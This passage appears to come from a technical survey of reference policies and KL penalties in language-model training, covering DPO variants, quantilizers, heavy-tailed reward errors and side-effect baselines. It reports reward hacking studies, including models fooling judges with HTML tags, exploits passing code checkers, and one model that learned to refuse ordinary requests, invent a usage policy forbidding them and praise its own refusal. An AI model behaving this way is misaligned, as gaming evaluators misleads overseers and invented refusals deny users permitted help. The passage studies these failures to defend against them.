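Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If training reaches the best policy before each replacement, the reward multiplies the odds of A by 7.4 in every round. The original reference gives A 10% of the time, and the model gives it 45% of the time after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that $i$ rounds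 lead to the same best policy as a single round with the original reference and a penalty strength of $\beta/i$.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used such resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Although the researchers set $\beta$ to just 0.0001, they found that the penalty could come to dominate the loss as training went on, which made the updates smaller. When test scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference and the optimiser. The first run became unstable and its scores declined towards the end. After a reset, the second run used the same settings and scores rose again. Since the reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients, the comparison can't show how much the new reference contributed.

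Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often a separate, larger reward model scored the models' summaries above reference summaries.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
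| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, none of the penalty strengths tested matched the resets, so the resets must do more than weaken the penalty, which a smaller $\beta$ would also do. The two procedures have the same best policy in theory but produced different models, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds.

Their explanation is that each round of training continues for a while after the reward stops rising. During this time, the gradients shrink and the model settles where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the reward. In one run they examined closely, the reward model's errors on the current answers fell during the same periods. But when they trained models to follow general instructions, a fixed reference did about as well as resets at two model sizes and better at the third (52.8% to 49.2%).

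### Training without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. This doesn't quite follow, since a model could move a long way and still benefit from a penalty on some of its changes. The researchers reached 50% on AIME 2024 with DAPO, compared with 30% in their first attempt with GRPO, but they made several other changes and did not test the effect of removing the penalty separately. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, followed DAPO and also omits the penalty.

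In a cleaner comparison, Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. A program checked the final answers in one version, while in the other a small language model with access to the right answer scored them from 1 to 5.

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
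| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty, no reference | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, training without a penalty left the larger model far worse than before. Models trained this way learned to fool the judge by adding brackets and new HTML tags. These results support the second justification for a reference, which depends on the reward being unreliable. But penalising large gradients, which discourages policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes to the parameters, worked best in all four cases, so a reference isn't the only possible protection.

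Developers still differ on whether to use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues write that recent work with rule-based rewards has generally dropped it, citing the reports on the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. They add that the developers of Kimi kept it to stabilise training. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, penalises departures from the supervised fine-tuned model to prevent degraded language, format changes and "exploitative outputs".

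*Scaling Up RL* suggests that whether to keep the penalty depends on the starting model. It says the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas the model it started from could already write coherent reasoning. This fits the first justification, because a penalty for moving away from a model is more useful if that model is good.

The starting model still influences the result when the penalty is removed. If every right answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, a model that gives many different correct solutions scores the same as one that repeats a single solution. Without a penalty, the starting model and the course of training determine which one the developer gets. With a very small penalty, the best policy among those that give only right answers keeps these answers in the proportions that the reference gave them.

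### The reference inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, makes the reference part of the reward itself. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In practice, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. If $y^+$ is the answer that people chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

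$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

In DPO, the language model acts as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. An answer scores zero when the model is exactly as likely to give it as the reference is, so each answer has its own zero point. Doubling an answer's probability adds $0.69\beta$ to its score, whether the probability rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can express essentially any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO sets that constant so that the soft value is zero.

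The quality of the implicit reward depends on the reference. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the reward is undefined for answers the reference gives zero probability and poorly calibrated for answers it gives low probability.

DPO also applies the reference differently from reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, typically from another model or from human annotators, and never samples answers from the current model. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it would stay the same if the model became half as likely to give both answers in a pair, even though the lost probability would have to go to answers outside the data. In reinforcement learning, the model would sample those other answers and incur a penalty if the reference gave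 them too little probability. Raheja and Pochhi conclude that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal policy, not throughout training, which helps explain why it overfits more easily.

### When the reference prefers the rejected answer

Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and let $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference. The strength of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to

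$$\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. It falls as the model improves on the reference, even if the model still ranks the answers wrongly.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −3 and $\Delta_\theta$ has risen to −1. The reference is 20 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one. The model is still 2.7 times as likely, but the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.73. The problem arises only when the reference prefers the rejected answer. When it prefers the chosen one, subtracting $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ makes the update stronger than it would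 be without a reference.

Reference models often give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues tested three references on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and even the best of them, a model already trained on preferences, did this in about 45% of pairs. In these cases $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative, and their method, HyPO, replaces it with zero. It otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In a test with Llama-3-8B, the trained model gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 60.4% of test pairs with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO.

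The full version of HyPO also uses a stronger reference and requires the model to favour the chosen answer by a fixed margin. Together, the three changes raised average win rates by 8.9 percentage points over DPO. Slightly more than half of the gain remained without the stronger reference and the margin. Going back to the ordinary reference while keeping the other two changes lowered win rates by 4.1 points, which supports the idea that a better model makes a better reference.

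Whether DPO stops too early depends on what the developer wants from the reference. Suppose people choose the better answer in Yuan and colleagues' example 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. The best policy under the KL penalty then has a log-probability difference of −3 + 1 = −2. A model that has reached −1 has moved past that optimum, so the weak update is appropriate. HyPO in effect discards the reference whenever it gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. This is sensible if the reference is merely convenient and the labels are reliable. If a label is wrong and the reference is right, HyPO reinforces the error more strongly than DPO does, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

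### Where DPO and reinforcement learning part ways

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have equivalent objectives only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

This is the condition given earlier for the best policy to favour the better answer. It failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference. Because the reward gaps were small, the reference must have preferred the rejected answer in nearly all of these pairs.

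The algebra behind DPO doesn't require this condition, as Yang and colleagues explain in an appendix. The two methods diverge because of how DPO uses the data. In the example with $\beta=0.5$ and a reference that gives A 10% of the time, the best policy under the KL penalty gives A 45% of the time. If people chose A over B in 73% of many comparisons, DPO would also arrive at 45%. But preference data usually contain each pair only once, and if A won that comparison, the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches 100%.

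With a single comparison per pair, the loss has no finite minimum even when the condition holds. Both methods still favour the chosen answer in that case, but they favour different answers when the condition fails. A reward model fitted to the same comparison would have a similar problem, because widening the gap between its two scores would always reduce its loss.

In practice, DPO's updates become weak long before it reaches that extreme. Yang and colleagues tracked pairs for which the model had improved on the reference but still ranked the rejected answer higher, and found that many stayed that way throughout DPO training. Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation, adds a margin to the loss to keep the updates strong for longer.

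One experiment tested the effect of a bad reference by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The resulting models preferred the rejected answer in 53%, 57% and 60% of the original pairs, respectively. With these models as references, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while a constrained method reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. Training also started from the same fine-tuned models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad reference from the effect of a bad starting model.

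Yang and colleagues also tried replacing negative values of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero, which is the central idea of HyPO. This gave a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their own method with the ordinary reference. They did not use the same judge to report a result for DPO with the ordinary reference, so their test does not show whether the replacement improved on DPO.

### Methods with no reference model, or an estimated one

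SimPO removes the reference and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Training requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Without division by $|y|$, an answer of 100 tokens would score far below one of 10 tokens, even if the model gave every token the same probability.

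SimPO's score still has an implicit reference, a model that assigns every token equal probability. If we use that model as the reference in DPO's log-ratio and divide by length, it adds the same constant to every answer's score, and the constant cancels in each comparison. SimPO is therefore equivalent to a length-adjusted form of DPO with this uniform reference, plus the margin. The uniform model is hard to defend as a prior because it contains no information about language, but it never gives a rejected answer a higher per-token probability than the chosen one.

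ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers with a term that raises their odds relative to the rejected ones. It needs no separate reference model, because the supervised part already draws the model towards the chosen answers.

KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it has no rejected answer to compare with a chosen one. It keeps DPO's implicit reward but measures it from a reference point, which it estimates during training from the KL divergence of the current model from the reference policy. The average implicit reward of the model's own answers is exactly $\beta$ times this divergence, so KTO compares each answer with roughly the model's current average, much as a mean-reward baseline does. But KTO passes the difference through an S-shaped function, so moving the reference point changes which answers influence training most.

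The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 from two studies. TR-DPO is a version of DPO that updates its reference during training.

| Method | Reference | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned from base (Yuan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Yuan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Frozen model | 24.3% | 40.9% | 25.1% |
| TR-DPO | Updated model | 31.8% | 46.7% | – |
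| HyPO, full version | Frozen model, ignored when it prefers the rejected answer | 34.7% | 49.5% | – |
| SimPO | None | 30.7% | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| ORPO | None | – | – | 17.3% |
| KTO | Frozen model and estimated reference point | 23.6% | 40.5% | 17.4% |

SimPO did better than DPO in all three columns, though by less than a point in the last. ORPO did much worse, so removing the reference isn't enough by itself to improve on DPO. DPO's own result on the same model and benchmark was almost 16 points higher in one study than in the other, a bigger gap than between any two methods in the same column. Training data and settings evidently matter at least as much as how a method treats the reference.

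The evidence for updating DPO's reference is also mixed. TR-DPO did much better than DPO in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on Reddit summaries, they scored within two points of each other for all four models. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets help reinforcement learning mainly by steering it away from errors in a reward model, and DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

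## Whether staying close to a reference policy keeps a model safe

The main safety argument for a reference policy is that if the reference rarely does harm, a model close to it should rarely do harm either. The strength of this argument depends on what "close" means. We get a firm guarantee by capping the ratio of the model's probability of taking any given action to the reference's. If the cap is ten, the model is at most ten times as likely as the reference to do harm. The KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of this ratio, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

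### Choosing from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer that has the firm guarantee. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it ranks the reference's possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=1$ it imitates the reference, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a system that always takes the best action the reference might take.

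Let $D(a)$ be the reference's probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The top actions have a total probability of $q$ under the reference, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) Therefore $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

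$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times the reference's. If the reference causes an accident once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. The bound holds for every possible $c$, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Picking the best of $n$ sampled answers has a similar guarantee. An answer can be picked only if it is sampled, so the probability of picking it is at most $n$ times its probability under the reference.

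A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, from the reference. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the one-in-a-million accident 20% of the time, which is 200,000 times as often as the reference does. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios over the policy's actions. The logarithm of 200,000 is only about 12, and it applies to only a fifth of the actions.

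### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on how safe the reference is, and rare disasters are hard to rule out by observation. If the reference takes 10,000 actions without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be about 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could then cause a disaster in 0.3% of its actions, which outweighs everything else if one disaster is bad enough.

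The proof also assumes that harm can't be negative. Suppose half of the reference's actions have hidden benefits worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm worth 100, so its hidden effects average zero. The top tenth by measured utility might contain only harmful actions, and then the quantilizer's hidden effects would average −100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

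The factor $1/q$ can multiply over many steps. Suppose a system types a six-digit code, the reference types random digits, and one code switches off an alarm and earns the highest measured utility. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that chooses the whole code at once has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of typing that one. If it instead chooses each digit from the best tenth of the options, it types the code every time, because each step raises the right digit's probability from 10% to 100%. In general, the bound after $n$ separate choices is $(1/q)^n$. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps, which is false here because no single digit does any harm by itself.

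Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Systems that maximised the flawed reward exploited it in all three. The hopping robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward and learned to fall over. Quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations did better than these systems on every task. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ was also clearly better at hopping than a system that imitated all the demonstrations, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These included pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an ideal quantilizer, but Carey's had to learn from samples, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four.

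### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A reward model gives a proxy reward, which is the true value of an answer plus some error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty keeps training from exploiting that error. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows.

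They prove that if the proxy reward of the reference's answers is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as we like. The policy copies the reference nearly all the time, but with probability $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant, it gives an answer with a reward above $t$. This adds at least about $k$ to the average reward. If the reference exceeds $t$ with probability $\bar F(t)$, the divergence is roughly

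$$\frac{k}{t}\,\log\frac{k/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log\bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail, $\bar F(t)=1/t^3$, with a light one, $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, for $k=10$. The average reward rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
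|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the extreme rewards come from errors and the true value is light-tailed, the policy is no more useful than the reference, because almost all its answers are the same as the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The penalised objective then has no best policy, because the sum $Z(x)$ in the formula for that policy is infinite. A quantilizer could not behave this way, because it limits how much more common any answer can become. The policy in the second row makes one-in-a-billion answers ten million times as common.

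Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true value and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. This can fail if the two are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for high scores gains nothing.

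To see which case is realistic, they measured two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, as did most of the scores for random text. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and it would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

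Keeping the reward within fixed limits removes the problem in theory. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty makes no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. This quantilizer-style bound is useful only when $\beta$ is fairly large, since the factor is 7.4 for $\beta=0.5$ but about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. Limiting the reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. A capped reward would give it no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

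### When the reference only imitates a trusted person

A language model used as a reference is usually a prediction of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time, and the trained model does the same. The trained model's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's divergence from the imitator is tiny, but the trained model's divergence from the person is infinite. Training an imitator makes the person's divergence from it small, which limits how much the imitator underestimates the probability of things the person does. It puts a much weaker limit on how much probability the imitator gives to things the person would never do.

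Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that predicts a person's behaviour using every computable explanation of it, with more weight on shorter explanations. Each explanation has a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some event happens, then maximises the reward. Until that event happens, both fit the data equally well. If the variant takes $k$ more bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the original. When the event happens, a trained model can switch to maximising the reward, and this adds at most about $0.69k$ to its total KL divergence from the imitator. With 100 extra bits, the total increase is at most about 69, however long the model goes on acting that way. Spread over 10,000 actions, that is about 0.007 per action.

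The bound doesn't depend on how safe the person is. More data helps only by making the remaining new events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real system is such an imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A trained agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and a fixed budget limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the short turns left room for more of them. The agent used much of its budget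 on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less consistently.

| Comparison of the teachers, judged by GPT-3.5 | First judged better | Second judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10 against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| Budget of 20 against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Budget of 20 against budget of 10 | 17.7% | 82.3% |

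A divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence, not the average per token. The experiment supports the claim that a trained model can switch to simple behaviour that people would avoid while adding little divergence. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising strategies tend to be simple.

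One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour. Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and another gives them 60%, 40% and 0%. The pessimistic imitator assigns them 60%, 25% and 0%, and uses the remaining 15% to ask the person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A model's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second.

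The imitator asks for help less often over time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that its total divergence from the person over $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest using several models to represent the plausible explanations, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the explanation that matters.

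### Similar actions that lead to different states

Even a trustworthy reference may not keep a model safe if the penalty compares only actions. Suppose a controller chooses a normal or a reduced dose of insulin every hour. The reference reduces the dose half the time and a trained policy does so 60% of the time, so the KL divergence per decision is 0.02. Over 1,000 hours, the trained policy has about an even chance of giving at least 600 reduced doses, while the reference would do so about once in seven billion runs. If that many reduced doses would harm the patient, the trained policy is dangerous despite staying close to a safe reference at each decision.

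Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this problem in a simulator of patients with diabetes. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward in general. Their alternative compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, known as the occupancy measure. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

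$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}\right]-1$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$ are the frequencies with which the trained and reference policies are in state $s$ and take action $a$. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ under the reference. Let $\tilde G$ be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference and $G$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

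$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, not its logarithm, so it heavily penalises making very rare behaviour slightly less rare. In the heavy-tailed example, as the threshold rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on visited states would still have the heavy-tail problem, so the choice of divergence matters as well as the choice of what to compare.

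Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in several simulations with flawed proxy rewards. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
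| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy reward, chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in all four tasks, but it barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic task and didn't improve on it in the glucose task. The penalty on visited states did better in all four. These results are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. The theoretical formula for the strength has a similar problem, since it depends on the unknown correlation $r$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

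For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the answer leads to no further states. In that setting, the chi-squared version achieved a true reward of 16.94, only slightly better than 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the reference policy. The distinction matters more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Tests on language models

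Recent experiments suggest that a KL penalty is an unreliable defence against reward hacking (earning proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted). In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to earn high scores from a judge built from Qwen3-14B, which scored answers without reasoning first. The judge was trained on scores from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also evaluated the results. Reward hacking was similar at all the penalty strengths they tried: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

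Ackermann and colleagues had more success against reward hacking with a penalty on large gradients than with a KL penalty. These results are consistent with the theory, which implies only that a strong enough KL penalty keeps the model near the reference. There may be no intermediate strength that blocks the hacks and still allows the improvements.

Liu and colleagues also trained models without a KL penalty against judges that reasoned before scoring. One of these models learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. These answers fooled gpt-oss-120b, and on a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A test that relies on a stronger judge can therefore miss reward hacking. The original Llama model presumably almost never writes such answers, so a limit on the ratio between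 the two models' probabilities should keep them rare.

A reference offers less protection against hacks that it already produces. Suppose a program checks answers to a coding problem. The reference's answers are 30% correct solutions, 3% exploits that the checker wrongly accepts, and 67% failures. Correct solutions and exploits earn the same reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty keeps them in the same ten-to-one ratio. With a weak penalty, it gives correct solutions 91% of the time and exploits 9% of the time. Exploits are then about three times as common as under the reference, the maximum increase that the quantilizer bound allows for $q=0.33$.

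*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment where preserving the reference's mix of accepted answers made the model worse. Without a strong penalty, training reduced the share of exploits among accepted answers to about 10 percentage points below the reference's. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training made exploits take over completely, and a pull towards the reference should help there. The paper concludes that the penalty is "not a free defense", because it helps only if the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

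A developer who can recognise bad answers can also penalise them directly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that under a KL penalty, a fully trained model must give up some average return to make bad outputs rarer. The loss is small if they are already rare. Removing answers that make up a share $x$ of the best policy's output lowers the penalised objective by $-\beta\log(1-x)$, or about $0.01\beta$ for a share of 1%. Finding those answers during training is harder, since a model that gives such an answer once in a million times will seldom produce an example to learn from.

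## Comparing the world with what would have happened otherwise

A reference policy limits how far a model's behaviour departs from another model's. A side-effect penalty limits how far an agent changes the world. Designers can't list everything that an agent should leave alone, so they penalise any difference between the present state and a baseline state. For taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent receives

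$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. An agent that has to cross a room would save a little time by walking into a vase, and an agent that has to make an omelette must break some eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the small gain from breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

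### Three baseline states

Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time $t$ if the agent acts as it really did for the first $k$ steps and then does nothing. The three usual baselines are:

| Baseline | $s'_t$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | $s_t^{(0)}$ | The world now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The world now if the agent had skipped only its last action |

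In the earlier thermostat example, the starting temperature was 65°F and the inaction baseline was 55°F. The stepwise inaction baseline would be the temperature after leaving the heater off for a single step, perhaps 64.9°F.

Krakovna and colleagues use two conveyor belts to show what can go wrong. The first carries a dish of sushi to a diner, who eats it when it arrives, and the agent has an unrelated task nearby. The second carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt.

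Suppose each episode lasts 20 steps and the item reaches the end of the belt at step 4. If the agent takes the vase off and puts it back, it breaks at step 6 instead. The deviation is 1 at each step where the item is intact in one of the two states and gone in the other, and the table shows the total over the episode.

| Baseline | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi away | Rescue the vase | Rescue it, then put it back |
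|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 17 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Inaction | 0 | 17 | 17 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized at every step after the diner eats the sushi, even though it played no part in the meal. It can avoid the penalty by interfering and taking the dish away. With the inaction baseline, the diner also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving it alone.

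The inaction baseline fails in the vase example because it encourages offsetting, in which the agent rescues the vase and then lets it break. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken at step 4, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent keeps its reward for the rescue even if it then puts the vase back. With a reward of 50 and $\beta=1$, it ends up with 33 if it keeps the vase safe and 48 if it lets the vase break.

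The stepwise inaction baseline penalises each action once. After the rescue, an intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has nothing to undo, and putting the vase back would cost a second penalty. (The figures in the last row assume that the method also looks ahead to delayed effects, since the item reaches the end of the belt only later.)

The two belts work the same way, and in both cases the starting-state baseline favours an intact item. That is right for the vase and wrong for the sushi only because people want the vase kept and the sushi eaten. None of the three baselines contains this information. The task reward supplies it for the vase, but only at the moment the agent rescues it.

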